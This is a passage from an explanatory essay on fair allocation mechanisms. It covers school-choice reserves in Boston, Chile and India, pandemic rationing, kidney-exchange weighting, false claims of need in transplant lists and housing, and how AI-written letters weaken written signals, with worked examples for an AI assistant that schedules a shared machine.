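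| Half the seats, as Boston ran it | 47.2% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Half the seats, open seats first | 54.8% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| All seats | 57.4% | 56.5% | 44.5% |

Abolishing the priority would have changed the assignment of only 3% of K1 applicants. Boston's 50% reserve had about the same effect as a reserve of 5% to 10% filled after the open seats.

A separate lottery for the open seats would not have solved the problem. It would have given local children who missed a reserved seat a fresh draw, but many locals would already have left the pool, so outsiders would still have outnumbered those who remained. In K1, the share of children placed at a walk-zone school would have risen by less than two percentage points, and slightly more children would have gone unplaced.

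The usual checks could not have caught the mistake. Ranking schools honestly was safe throughout, and an auditor looking for justified envy under the priorities in the program would have found none. The clue was that local children consistently got about half the seats at popular schools, when they should also have won some of the open seats.

A political dispute brought this to light. In 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino called for children to attend schools closer to home, and the city held more than 70 public meetings on how to do it. Sönmez and his colleagues told officials in January 2013 that filling the open seats first would restore the compromise of 1999. By then, many members of the advisory committee favoured a new plan that gave each family a list of schools based on its address. Neighbourhood advocates were upset to learn that the reserve had not worked, while supporters of wider choice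 wanted either to keep the existing order or to scrap the reserve. The committee recommended postponing the question. Sönmez and Parag Pathak then testified that the city had so far misled the public by accident, but would now be doing so deliberately. The superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed abolishing walk-zone priority, and the city did so that March.

The minimal repair was therefore not adopted, even though the diagnosis was right. Families on both sides had spent years defending or resenting a priority that had almost no effect.

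Changing the order at one school can also affect admissions at others. Filling open seats earlier never reduces the number of local children a school admits, but any additional local children it admits displace others, who then apply elsewhere. Dur and colleagues construct examples in which the total number of children at their local schools falls as a result, although in Boston's data it rose.

### People who belong to two categories

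Processing order also matters when reserves overlap. Suppose an employer has two jobs, one reserved for women and one for disabled people, and gives any unused reserved job to the highest-scoring remaining applicant. The applicants are a disabled woman who scores 100, a man without a disability who scores 90, and a woman without a disability who scores 80. If the employer fills the women's job first, the disabled woman gets it. Nobody else qualifies for the other reserved job, so it goes to the man. If the employer fills the job for disabled people first, the disabled woman gets that one and the other woman gets the women's job, so both jobs go to people they were reserved for.

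No fixed order of categories solves this in general, because the best order depends on who applies. For cases where every category ranks people by the same score, Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez proposed leaving the disabled woman's category undecided at first. She is guaranteed one of the two jobs, and the allocator picks her category later, once it is clear which choice uses the reserves most fully.

Chile's school system has a harder version of the problem, because its reserves rank pupils differently. Some selective schools have one reserve for high achievers and another for disadvantaged children. In *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026) reconstructed the official procedure and reproduced all of its nearly 3.8 million published results from 2017 to 2025. Counting each school programme once per year, they found 127 cases with both reserves. In 25 of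 these, the procedure used fewer reserved places than it could have, 285 fewer in total. Most of this shortfall came from which category the system recorded for pupils who were admitted anyway.

The law does not say which of the two reserves comes first. When Doğan and colleagues reversed the order, the number of cases with a shortfall rose from 25 to 104, and the number of places involved rose to 962. Up to 591 of those places might have affected who got in.

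They also designed a strategyproof version that avoids the shortfall whichever reserve comes first. The order still changed which school programme 1,185 applicants received. Among affected pupils who qualified for only one reserve, more than 81% did better when the other reserve came first, so going first was usually a disadvantage, as in Boston. Somebody still has to choose between the two groups, even with an algorithm that stops reserved places from going to waste.

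### A judgment that rewarded hiding one's caste

India's courts understood the difference between the two processing orders and used both. The country reserves public jobs and places in education for historically disadvantaged castes and tribes. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that members of these groups who win an open position on merit do not count towards the reserve, so open positions have to be filled first. Many states protect women and disabled people differently, by guaranteeing them a minimum number of positions within each category, including the open one.

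Combining caste and tribe reservations with guaranteed minimums for women caused problems. In *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of U.P.* (1995), the court set out a procedure that first filled the positions without regard to the minimums. If a category then had too few women, women replaced the lowest-scoring men. In the open category, however, only women from outside the reserved castes and tribes could replace them.

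Suppose there are two open jobs, and at least one must go to a woman. Two men score 95 and 90. A woman from a reserved caste scores 85, and a woman from no reserved group scores 70. Higher-scoring members of the first woman's caste have already filled the jobs reserved for it. The men initially take both open jobs, but a woman must then replace the man who scored 90. Under the 1995 procedure, the woman who scored 70 replaces him. The woman who scored 85 has justified envy. She would have got the job if she had not declared her caste, so a procedure meant to help her gave her a reason to hide it.

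The procedure led to years of litigation and repeatedly interrupted public recruitment. In a 2013 case in Rajasthan, Megha Shetty challenged the appointment of eight women to open jobs set aside for women. The eight were from the Other Backward Classes, one of the protected categories, and Shetty belonged to none. She ranked 184th on the merit list, while the lowest of the eight ranked 125th. Her argument followed from the 1995 judgment, but the state's High Court dismissed it, citing the eight women's better results. Other High Courts enforced the exclusion.

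The Supreme Court removed it in *Saurav Yadav v. State of U.P.* (2020). Sönmez and Yenmez had identified the fault in 2019 and proposed the same repair, letting all women compete for the open jobs set aside for women. Sönmez counts the judgment as support for his method. It at least supports the diagnosis, though several High Courts had reached the same result before the economists wrote about it. The rest of the procedure could stay unchanged, because a single eligibility restriction had caused the damage.

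### Reserves in the pandemic

In April 2020 Sönmez, Pathak, Yenmez and Ünver proposed a reserve system for ventilators. A hospital could allocate most of them by medical score and give essential workers priority for the rest. This would have addressed the concern that kept task forces in Minnesota and New York from giving those workers priority. No state adopted the proposal for ventilators at the time.

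That month, Massachusetts issued its own guidelines, and the *Boston Globe* reported that they gave preference to medical personnel. The text discussed such a preference, but the scoring rule did not contain one, so a hospital following the text could have treated a sick nurse differently from one following the score. The state later removed the ambiguous wording.

Reserve systems had more success with drugs and vaccines. A hospital group in western Pennsylvania used one, in the form of a weighted lottery, to allocate the antiviral drug remdesivir. In October 2020 a committee of the US National Academies recommended holding back 10% of the federal vaccine supply for socially vulnerable areas. Tennessee adopted a reserve within days. Massachusetts followed with a 20% reserve for hard-hit communities, which it filled after the open doses. California reserved doses for hard-hit communities and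 for teachers. At least 12 states and several large cities used reserves at some point between December 2020 and May 2021.

The reserved share can be much larger. Richmond and Henrico in Virginia divided all the doses in one phase of their vaccination campaign among four categories: 50% for people aged 65 and over, 23% for frontline workers, 23% for younger people with other illnesses, and 4% for people remaining from the previous phase and residents of shared facilities. The published plan listed the factors that counted within most categories but did not fully specify how to combine them.

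Massachusetts was more precise when it rationed antibody treatments in November 2020.

| | Open category | Vulnerable category |
|---|---|---|
| Share of treatments | 80% | 20% |
| Who is eligible | all patients | residents of areas with high social vulnerability or many infections |
| Who comes first | people aged 65 or over, or with a body mass index of at least 35 | the same |
| Who comes next | other patients who meet the federal criteria | the same |
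| Ties | lottery | lottery |
| Processing order | first | second |

Sönmez helped design this system and promoted reserves throughout the pandemic, so his account is partly advocacy. He cites a report in which doctors at Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that used the system, found that it increased access for vulnerable patients. The report is evidence that a busy hospital can run a reserve, but it does not show whether 20% was the right share.

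### Asking the public for the weights

Somebody has to choose the shares and points, and researchers have tried asking the public. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the choice among them determines who gets a kidney. Committees commonly set the weights for such choices ad hoc.

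The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics a kidney policy should consider and four it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. Having dependants was much less popular, with 18 mentions in favour.

A second survey used the top three attributes to describe eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had no other major illness or had skin cancer in remission. The survey showed 289 people all 28 possible pairs and asked who should get the only kidney. Respondents chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94.0% of her comparisons, and the 70-year-old with a history of heavy drinking and skin cancer in 6.4%.

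To turn the answers into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient i a score pᵢ such that

probability that people choose i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The top patient's score was fixed at 1. The young patient who rarely drank but had had cancer came second with 0.236, and the last patient scored 0.003. The model predicts that people would choose the top patient over the second about 81% of the time, since 1 / 1.236 ≈ 0.81.

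The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the solution with the highest total weight among those that reached this number. The weights could therefore never reduce the number of transplants on a given day. In five-year simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, patients of the most favoured type were nearly twice as likely to find a match as patients of the least favoured type. Almost all of the difference was among people whose blood types made them hard to match.

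Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results barely changed, so for breaking ties, the survey had in effect produced a priority order. This is fortunate, because a score measures how often people prefer one patient to another. As the researchers point out, this does not show that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second.

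They presented the study as a demonstration and advised against using its weights in a real exchange. The participants were online workers without medical advice, and the instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably made it more popular. A real policy would also need more than two ages, and a say for patients, donors and doctors. There is also a moral objection, since agreement among strangers does not show that a hospital should give heavy drinkers lower priority, even if most participants think they deserve a kidney less.

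*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports studies of 30 and 82 people who answered the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals almost never changed their minds. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. A single survey is therefore least reliable on controversial choices, which most need settling. The average of many people's answers may be steadier than any one person's, but the studies did not test this. Repeating the survey before adopting its weights would be an easy way to check.

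### What to write down for an AI allocator

An operator who tells an AI assistant to "give some priority to urgent work" has left most of these choices to the assistant. Suppose the shared machine now serves a whole institute and has 100 one-hour slots a week. A usable policy could be as short as this:

| To settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Categories and shares | 70 slots are open to everyone, and 30 are for work with an outside deadline in the next seven days. Unused reserved slots become open. |
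| Evidence | The deadline must appear in the institute's grant or contract records. |
| Processing order | The assistant fills the open slots first. |
| Order and tie-break | Everyone has the same priority within a category. The assistant draws one random number per person and records it before requests arrive. |
| Changes | Only the head of the institute can change the policy, in writing, from the following week. |

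The entry on evidence matters because people can invent deadlines, and the assistant should not have to judge how convincing a message sounds. The entry should also cover what happens when a record is missing, or the assistant will have to improvise. India's experience is a reason to check that people who prove they qualify for a reserved slot don't lose their chance at an open one by doing so.

If the institute later adds a second reserve, say for new staff, the policy has to cover people who qualify for both. The operator could fix the order in which the reserves are filled, which is easy to explain, or let the assistant assign these people to categories so that the reserves are used as fully as possible.

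The entry on changes protects the guarantee of honest ranking, which requires a priority order that does not depend on the week's requests. It also keeps a persuasive colleague from renegotiating the policy in conversation with the assistant. Strict ranks by authority make sense here, since two people with equal power to rewrite the order could keep overruling each other. The assistant should keep each version of the policy with the allocations made under it, so that anyone who complains can see which order applied.

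The assistant may still not do what its written instructions say, as happened in Boston. The operator can test this with invented requests from 100 people with deadlines and 100 without, each asking for one slot. Lottery numbers should be spread evenly between the two groups. If the assistant fills the open slots first, 65 people with deadlines should get a slot. If only 50 do, it is filling the reserved slots first. She can also rerun a few real weeks without the reserve. If almost nobody's slot changes, the reserve is doing little to help people with deadlines.

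## Claims of need that the allocator cannot check

An institute's records can show whether Ana has a deadline this week, but the assistant has only her word that her job needs eight hours or matters more than Ben's. Strategyproofness doesn't protect against false claims of this kind, because it covers what claimants say they want, not what they say they need.

Suppose the assistant runs deferred acceptance on the three slots, but moves anyone who reports an emergency to the top of every priority order. If nobody reports one, Ana gets the morning, Ben the afternoon and Chloe the night. If Chloe invents an emergency, she gets the morning, Ben still gets the afternoon ahead of Ana, and Ana gets the night. Lying about her need gets Chloe out of the night slot, which no false ranking could have done.

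Need is harder to elicit than preference because everyone wants to look needy. Take a single slot that everybody wants, and let p(c) be the chance of getting it for someone who claims a level of need c. If one claim gives a better chance than another, everybody will make it. Honesty is therefore safe only if

p(c) = p(c′) for all claims c and c′,

and then the allocator is ignoring what people say. To do better it needs some further fact to work with. Perhaps people can have too much of the good, or exaggerating costs them something, or they will be back next week, or somebody can check.

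### Twelve hours and three claims

Suppose the machine's time now comes in hours, and there are 12 to share. Ana needs 3, Ben 5 and Chloe 8, and none of them can use more than they need. The obvious method is to divide the hours in proportion to how many each person claims to need.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True need | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Proportional, honest claims | 2.25 | 3.75 | 6 |
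| Proportional, Chloe claims 16 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Proportional, everyone exaggerates | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Uniform rule | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With honest claims, everyone gets three quarters of what they need. If Chloe doubles her claim, she gets all eight hours she needs at the others' expense, and they will presumably raise their own claims in response. If nobody may claim more than the twelve hours available, the claims settle at 8 hours for Ana and 12 each for Ben and Chloe, because Ana then gets the three hours she needs and the other two cannot claim more.

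The *uniform rule* reaches the same allocation without the lies. It sets one cap for everybody and gives each person her claim or the cap, whichever is smaller:

xᵢ = min(dᵢ, c), with c chosen so that the shares add up to 12.

Here dᵢ is person i's claim and the cap c is 4.5 hours. Yves Sprumont showed in 1991 that this is the only efficient and strategyproof way to divide such a good that does not depend on who the claimants are. Honesty is safe because each person again chooses from a menu set by the others' claims. Given the other two claims, Chloe can have any amount up to 4.5 hours. Claiming 16 doesn't raise that limit, because her claim is already above it, and claiming less than 4.5 gets her less. Ana can have anything up to 4 hours, and an honest claim gets her the 3 she wants.

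Chloe now gets only 56% of what she needs, while Ana gets all of hers and Ben gets 90%. Under honest proportional sharing, each would get 75%. An operator who wants to meet an equal share of each person's need will find this hard to accept, but the equal split was not achievable in practice, because it depended on honest claims and people had a reason to inflate theirs.

The operator can soften the result with facts that don't depend on anyone's word. If Chloe runs jobs for two people, the operator can give her two caps. The cap then falls to 3 hours, so Ana and Ben get 3 each and Chloe gets 6. Nobody gains by misstating their need as long as the operator sets the number of caps per person beforehand.

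### Requests that arrive one at a time

An assistant, like a relief organisation, often has to answer one request before it has seen the next. During the Covid pandemic, the American charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on what health facilities said they needed. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states may have asked for more supplies than they needed.

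*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) cites both cases and studies the general problem. In its model, a planner visits people in turn. The planner knows how needs tend to vary but not what each person needs today, and it cannot take back what it has given. It wants to avoid meeting a large share of need for the people it visits early and a small share for those it visits later.

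They prove that here too, the rules that keep honesty safe are menus, with amounts of the good as the items. A cap is the simplest such menu, since it offers any amount up to a limit. A menu can also have gaps. Suppose the assistant offers any amount up to 2 hours, or exactly 5. If an hour too many is as bad as an hour too few, someone who needs 3 hours takes 2, and someone who needs 4 takes 5. For a gap between v and u, the dividing line is

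(v + αu) / (1 + α),

where α is the cost of a surplus hour relative to a missing one.

With two people to serve, a cap is the best strategyproof rule for the first of them if surplus does little enough harm. When larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones, "little enough" means that a surplus unit does no more harm than a missing one. Other rules can do better than caps when surplus is very harmful. In one example with α = 10, the best cap scores about 0.35 on the planner's fairness measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and a menu with a gap scores about 0.37. I doubt many operators would think a gain of 0.02 justifies having to explain such a menu to their users.

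Trusting people's claims is a much worse mistake. Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 cases with three people each. When supply was 40% of expected need, a planner using the rule that would be ideal if everyone were honest lost an average of 36.4% to exaggeration, on a scale where 100% means meeting everyone's need. The loss was smaller when supply was very low, because the rule then limits even large claims, and when supply was plentiful, because nobody then needs to exaggerate. The best strategyproof rule recovered only part of the loss. Averaged over all levels of supply, it gained between 8% and 12% in the cases where surplus did people little harm.

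These results assume that the planner knows the usual spread of needs. An assistant in its first month lacks this information, and if it learns the spread from past claims, people can influence next month's cap through what they claim this month.

### Treatments that buy a place in the queue

Under a cap, the allocator ignores any need people claim above it. An allocator meant to serve the neediest first has to give some claims more weight, and its designers may hope that false claims are too much trouble to make.

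American heart transplants are a test of this. In October 2018 the national waiting list moved from three levels of urgency to six, and patients' places came to depend more on the treatment they were receiving. Patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device threaded into the main artery to help the heart, could qualify for the second-highest level if they also met strict criteria for blood flow. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review, reports that use of the pump to support patients until a transplant then rose by more than 300%. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that the share of high-urgency patients with a balloon pump rose from 12% before the change to 42% after it, excluding patients on a heart-lung machine.

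Some of that increase may be good medicine. In the same comparison, the average wait fell from 71 days to 19 and deaths on the waiting list from 19% to 7%. But deaths would also fall if doctors were fitting pumps to patients who were less ill, so those figures don't show whether the extra pumps were medically justified. Stronger evidence comes from patients with heart conditions for which such devices generally do little. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* found that most patients with these conditions joined the list at the fourth level and tended to be at the second by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. Inserting a pump is invasive and risky, which makes it a costly signal in the economist's sense, but doctors evidently judged the higher priority worth the risk.

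Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, work out how an allocator should respond. In their model each person has a true level of deservingness, θ, and can make it look higher at a cost of η per point. The good is worth 1 to everybody. If Q(θ) is the chance of getting it at level θ, nobody has a reason to inflate as long as

Q(θ′) − Q(θ) ≤ η(θ′ − θ) whenever θ′ is higher than θ.

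In words, a higher score must not improve someone's chances by more than it would cost to fake.

A strict cutoff badly violates this condition. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, everyone with at least 7 gets a slot, and the burden of faking each point equals a quarter of the slot's value. Anyone with a true score between 3 and 7 then gains by inflating it to 7. Someone at 4, for example, has to fake three points, a burden equal to three quarters of the slot's value. Because slots are limited, the cutoff then rises, and people whose true score is 7 have to inflate theirs too.

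The remedy is to replace the cliff with a slope.

| True score | 5 or less | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with a cutoff at 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance with a slope | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Each extra point now raises a person's chances by 25 percentage points, and faking it takes effort that exactly offsets that benefit, so nobody gains by inflating their score. The allocator sometimes serves someone with a score of 6 ahead of someone with an 8, but everybody is saved the effort of inflating. Li and Qiu prove that randomising around the cutoff is part of the best rule when there are many people and a fair number of places, as in public housing. When many people compete for a single prize, such as a fellowship, the best rule randomises among the top candidates, who are almost equally deserving and would otherwise put the most effort into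 outdoing one another.

They also find that, over any range of scores, the allocator should either remove the incentive to inflate completely or rank people strictly and accept the waste. Strict ranking can be worth the waste when sorting people correctly matters a great deal, because in their model people with higher true scores still rank higher after everyone has inflated.

### When a convincing claim costs almost nothing

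The slope depends on η, the effort needed to fake a point. For written claims, that effort has fallen sharply because a language model can plausibly present a routine job as an emergency in seconds.

The best evidence comes from job applications, where employers used to treat a tailored letter as a sign of a good worker. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short contracts. They used a language model to measure how closely each written proposal fitted the job. Before such models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

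After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would succeed. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same website to study the introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers, who turned to workers' job histories instead.

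To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before language models, then simulated it without written signals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Total welfare fell by only 1%, partly because the less able workers charged less. When an allocator of housing or machine time picks the wrong person, no lower price offsets the mistake.

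Neither study looked at claims of need, so applying their findings on cover letters to hardship letters is an inference. I think it is safe because the formula above doesn't depend on what the letter is about. The table shows how much a rule that gives no one a reason to lie can favour a score of 10 over a score of 0 as faking gets easier.

| Cost of faking one point, as a share of the slot's value | Largest possible difference in chances |
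|---|---|
| 25% | 100 percentage points |
| 5% | 50 percentage points |
| 1% | 10 percentage points |
| nothing | none |

The rule at the bottom of the table is a plain lottery, as it is for the single slot that everybody wants. An institution that keeps its old rule instead will continue to rank people by their letters, and the ranking will increasingly reflect who was willing to exaggerate.

Long forms and personal statements also kept out people who deserved help but wrote badly, lacked time or didn't speak the language well. AI assistance removes that barrier for them as well as for people who are lying. Both effects are reasons for the allocator to stop treating the quality of the writing as evidence. Making the form longer would be a mistake, because the extra work would fall entirely on applicants without an AI assistant.

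### Credits that carry over

If the same people come back, an allocator can make exaggeration expensive without reading anyone's letter. Someone who takes more today gets less later.

The uniform rule ignores what people received in earlier rounds. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) consider people who pool computing resources, each contributing the same amount every round. If units beyond a person's need are worthless to her, applying a common cap afresh each round is efficient and strategyproof, and leaves nobody worse off than if she had kept her own share. It can still be very unfair over time. In their example, three people each contribute one unit per round. Two need 2 units every round, while the third needs nothing for two rounds and then 6 units.

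| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cap: first and second person, each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Common cap: third person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With credits: first and second person, each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| With credits: third person | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three needs 6 units in total, but under the cap the third gets a quarter of what each of the others gets. With credits, she earns one credit for each unit she lends and can reclaim those units in round 3.

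However, Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that respects such credits can be efficient and strategyproof while treating people alike regardless of name. Today's report changes tomorrow's balance, so people who plan ahead may gain by misreporting. Their own rule, LendRecoup, respects credits and is efficient, but it is strategyproof only for people who consider just the current round. The common cap is also fragile, because earlier work they cite shows that no rule that decides round by round can be both efficient and strategyproof if surplus units still have some value.

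Credits also help only with needs that vary. Chloe can borrow if she needs 8 hours today and none tomorrow, but if she needs 8 hours every day, she soon runs out of credit and somebody has to decide whether to give her a larger allowance.

Since 2005, Feeding America has let American food banks bid for truckloads of donated food in an artificial currency that buys nothing else. A food bank that overstates its need for cereal has less left for other food. The bids also reflect local information that head office lacks, such as what is already in each warehouse. Salamat and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the economist Canice Prendergast on the value of that information. The auction discourages exaggeration about particular goods, but it doesn't measure each food bank's overall need. The network still has to decide how much currency each one receives, and it gives more to those that serve more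 poor people, using figures that food banks can't simply make up.

Theory offers stronger guarantees when claimants can pay with something they value. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to accept or refuse computing jobs whose value, length and size the provider can't verify. Stating a higher value never lowers a request's chance of acceptance, and stating a longer job never raises it. Accepted users pay the lowest value they could have stated and still been accepted, so they lose nothing by being honest. In a test with four resources, the method reached 97.8% of an upper limit on welfare, compared with 89.0% for first come, first served. Departments with real budgets could use it, though it would favour the richer ones.

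Rules that constantly adjust to demand need particular care because agents can learn to manipulate the adjustments. In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) simulated software agents that learned by trial and error under a standard method that updates an internal price after every request. The agents learned to misreport in order to move the price. The paper's remedy combines payments, occasional random allocations and a price that stays fixed for long periods.

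### Checking the claim

Checking is the only remedy that lets an allocator give Chloe her eight hours because she needs them. How well it works depends on when the allocator checks, who supplies the evidence and what happens if the claim fails.

The American heart transplant list reviews some claims of need too late. A hospital can request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for a given level of urgency but whom it considers just as ill. The patient moves up at once, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,269 patients with such requests between October 2018 and the end of 2023. Boards approved 96.9% of all requests. Requests took a median of three days just to reach the board, and 25.2% of the patients had received a heart by then.

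The boards denied 115 patients' requests for higher priority after those patients had already received hearts. Of the 67 who received them at the second-highest priority level, 32 would otherwise have been at the fourth level and 19 at the sixth, the lowest. The 115 patients received hearts ahead of 7,381 other candidates, of whom 117 died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. At most 115 of the candidates passed over could have received one of these hearts, so the figure of 7,381 exaggerates the harm.

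Most exceptions may well be honest. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* finds that patients with exceptions at the top two levels died less often than others at those levels, but much more often than patients at lower levels, so no other level would have suited them better. Ahn and colleagues still argue for reviewing requests before patients move up, noting that only 1.1% of patients died or deteriorated too far while their applications were pending. But this is weak evidence that waiting for review is safe, because those patients already had the higher priority and many quickly got a heart. The liver list provides better evidence for advance review. A national board began reviewing requests in advance there in 2019, and decisions became faster and approvals rarer, with no effect on deaths among those waiting.

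In Germany, a patient's place on the liver transplant list depended on a score calculated from three medical measurements, and the doctors treating the patient could enter the figures themselves. In 2012 it emerged that some doctors had falsified them. A commission then examined all 24 German liver programmes, and DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports that it found systematic and deliberate misstatements at four. AWMF's *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin* (2013) gives the final count for those four.

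| Centre | Patients checked | Patients with breaches of the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 105 | 79 |
| Munich (Technical University) | 135 | 38 |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 |
| Münster | 67 | 26 |

These breaches include disregarded rules as well as false data. Prosecutors said that the Leipzig clinic had wrongly listed 37 patients as needing dialysis, according to The Irish Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records*. But inspectors found only minor breaches at 15 of the 24 centres and did not suspect deliberate falsehood there, the broadcaster BRF reported.

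Money does not seem to have been the main motive. In *The Silence of Organizations*, Zeier (2021), who heads a kidney department in Heidelberg, mainly blames the shortage of organs, but also competition between centres, steep hierarchies and the absence of outside control. Doctors who watched their own patients dying could help them by changing a number, which harmed patients they would never meet. An allocator should expect similar misreporting from anyone who speaks for a single claimant, however decent their motives.

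German hospitals have since separated the two jobs. In most centres a transplant coordinator enters the data, and the treating doctors no longer have access to the database. Inspectors also visit even when no one suspects wrongdoing. Punishing doctors has been harder. Prosecutors sought eight years in prison for the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen, but the court acquitted him in 2015. Germany's highest criminal court upheld the acquittal, holding that breaching the medical association's guidelines was not in itself a crime (BGH 2017).

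That weakens inspections, because rarer checks need heavier penalties. Let G be what a false claim gains if nobody checks it, F the penalty if somebody does, and q the chance of a check. Lying doesn't pay if

qF ≥ (1 − q)G.

If the operator of the shared machine checks one claim in ten, the penalty for a false claim has to be at least nine times what the claimant would have gained from it, such as losing the next nine good slots. If she checks one in four, losing three slots is enough.

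Gaming may also reduce the supply of the scarce good. *Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany* reports 1,046 deceased donors in 2012, down 12.8% from the year before, and 876 in 2013. Many people blamed the scandal for the decline. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* questions this explanation, because surveys found that public support for donation stayed high, and the share of Germans with a donor card almost doubled over the decade.

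False claims of need are less well documented in housing. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005, in a case cited by Li and Qiu, that applicants for public housing understated their income and hid assets to qualify. Homelessness questionnaires have the same weakness. An applicant who knows which answers earn points can give them, while one who is ashamed of the true answers loses her place. This is one reason to prefer administrative records, as Allegheny County now does, since a history of emergency room visits is much harder to invent than an answer about them. But someone in great need who has avoided hospitals and public agencies may have hardly any record, so the allocator still needs a way to hear from her and a person who can investigate what she says.

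Checking everyone would be slow and often unnecessary. In 2014, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman worked out how to allocate a single good when each check takes time or money. The allocator names a default recipient and a threshold. If nobody else claims a need above the threshold, the default recipient gets the good without any check. Otherwise the allocator checks the strongest claim, and whoever made it gets the good if it is true. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because an exaggerated claim could win only by being the strongest, and the allocator would then check it.

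The default user of the shared machine could be whoever is next in the rotation. If Ben is next and both Ana and Chloe report emergencies, the assistant checks the more serious report against the institute's records rather than relying on a forwarded letter, which a language model could also write.

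## How people and their AI delegates report

Deferred acceptance makes honest ranking safe for applicants, yet many of them misreport their preferences. The best-studied group is American medical students, who rank hospital training programmes in a national match that uses a version of the rule. Researchers can't observe the students' true preferences, so Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 students a second match with known preferences shortly after the deadline for the real one (*An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, 2018).

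Each student applied to five invented programmes in competition with 49 simulated applicants. A place at the best programme paid a $50 gift card, a place at the worst paid $7.50, and a student who matched nowhere got $5. The honest ranking therefore followed the dollar amounts, but 23.3% of the students submitted a different one. Most of them put the programmes in the wrong order, and others left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, and the rest earned $22.80. Part of this gap came from the test scores that the researchers assigned at random, because a low score both reduced earnings and made misreporting more likely.

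The task seems to reflect what students do in the real match. Among students who admitted misreporting in the real match, 33.0% also misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others. Students' rankings should not depend on how competitive they think they are, but in a survey at one medical school reported in *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020), 63% of 140 students said this would influence their ranking at least moderately.

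### Turning down free tuition

Admissions records contain only the submitted rankings, but some rankings are very hard to explain as honest. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, by Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer, reports that applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel often stated that they would rather not receive funding. *Strategic “Mistakes”*, a set of slides by Artemov, Che and He (2018), reports that 19% of applicants made such clear mistakes.

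*Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance at a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these mistakes changed the outcome, at an average cost of $6,600, so roughly one or two in every hundred applicants lost money.

Australian data look similar. In *Strategic 'Mistakes'* (2017), Artemov, Che and He found that most of the clear mistakes there did not affect the result. Some applicants had listed the full-fee version of a course and left out the cheaper one. The omission made no difference if the cheaper version really was out of reach.

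Many applicants seem to drop options they don't expect to get. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) cites evidence from Chile that applicants leave out programmes where their chances are very small, even when their lists have room. An earlier version of the Hungarian study, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, reports that the rate of mistakes quadrupled in programmes where a reform had made waivers harder to get. An applicant who drops options this way may misjudge her chances, and under deferred acceptance she gains nothing by trying to judge them.

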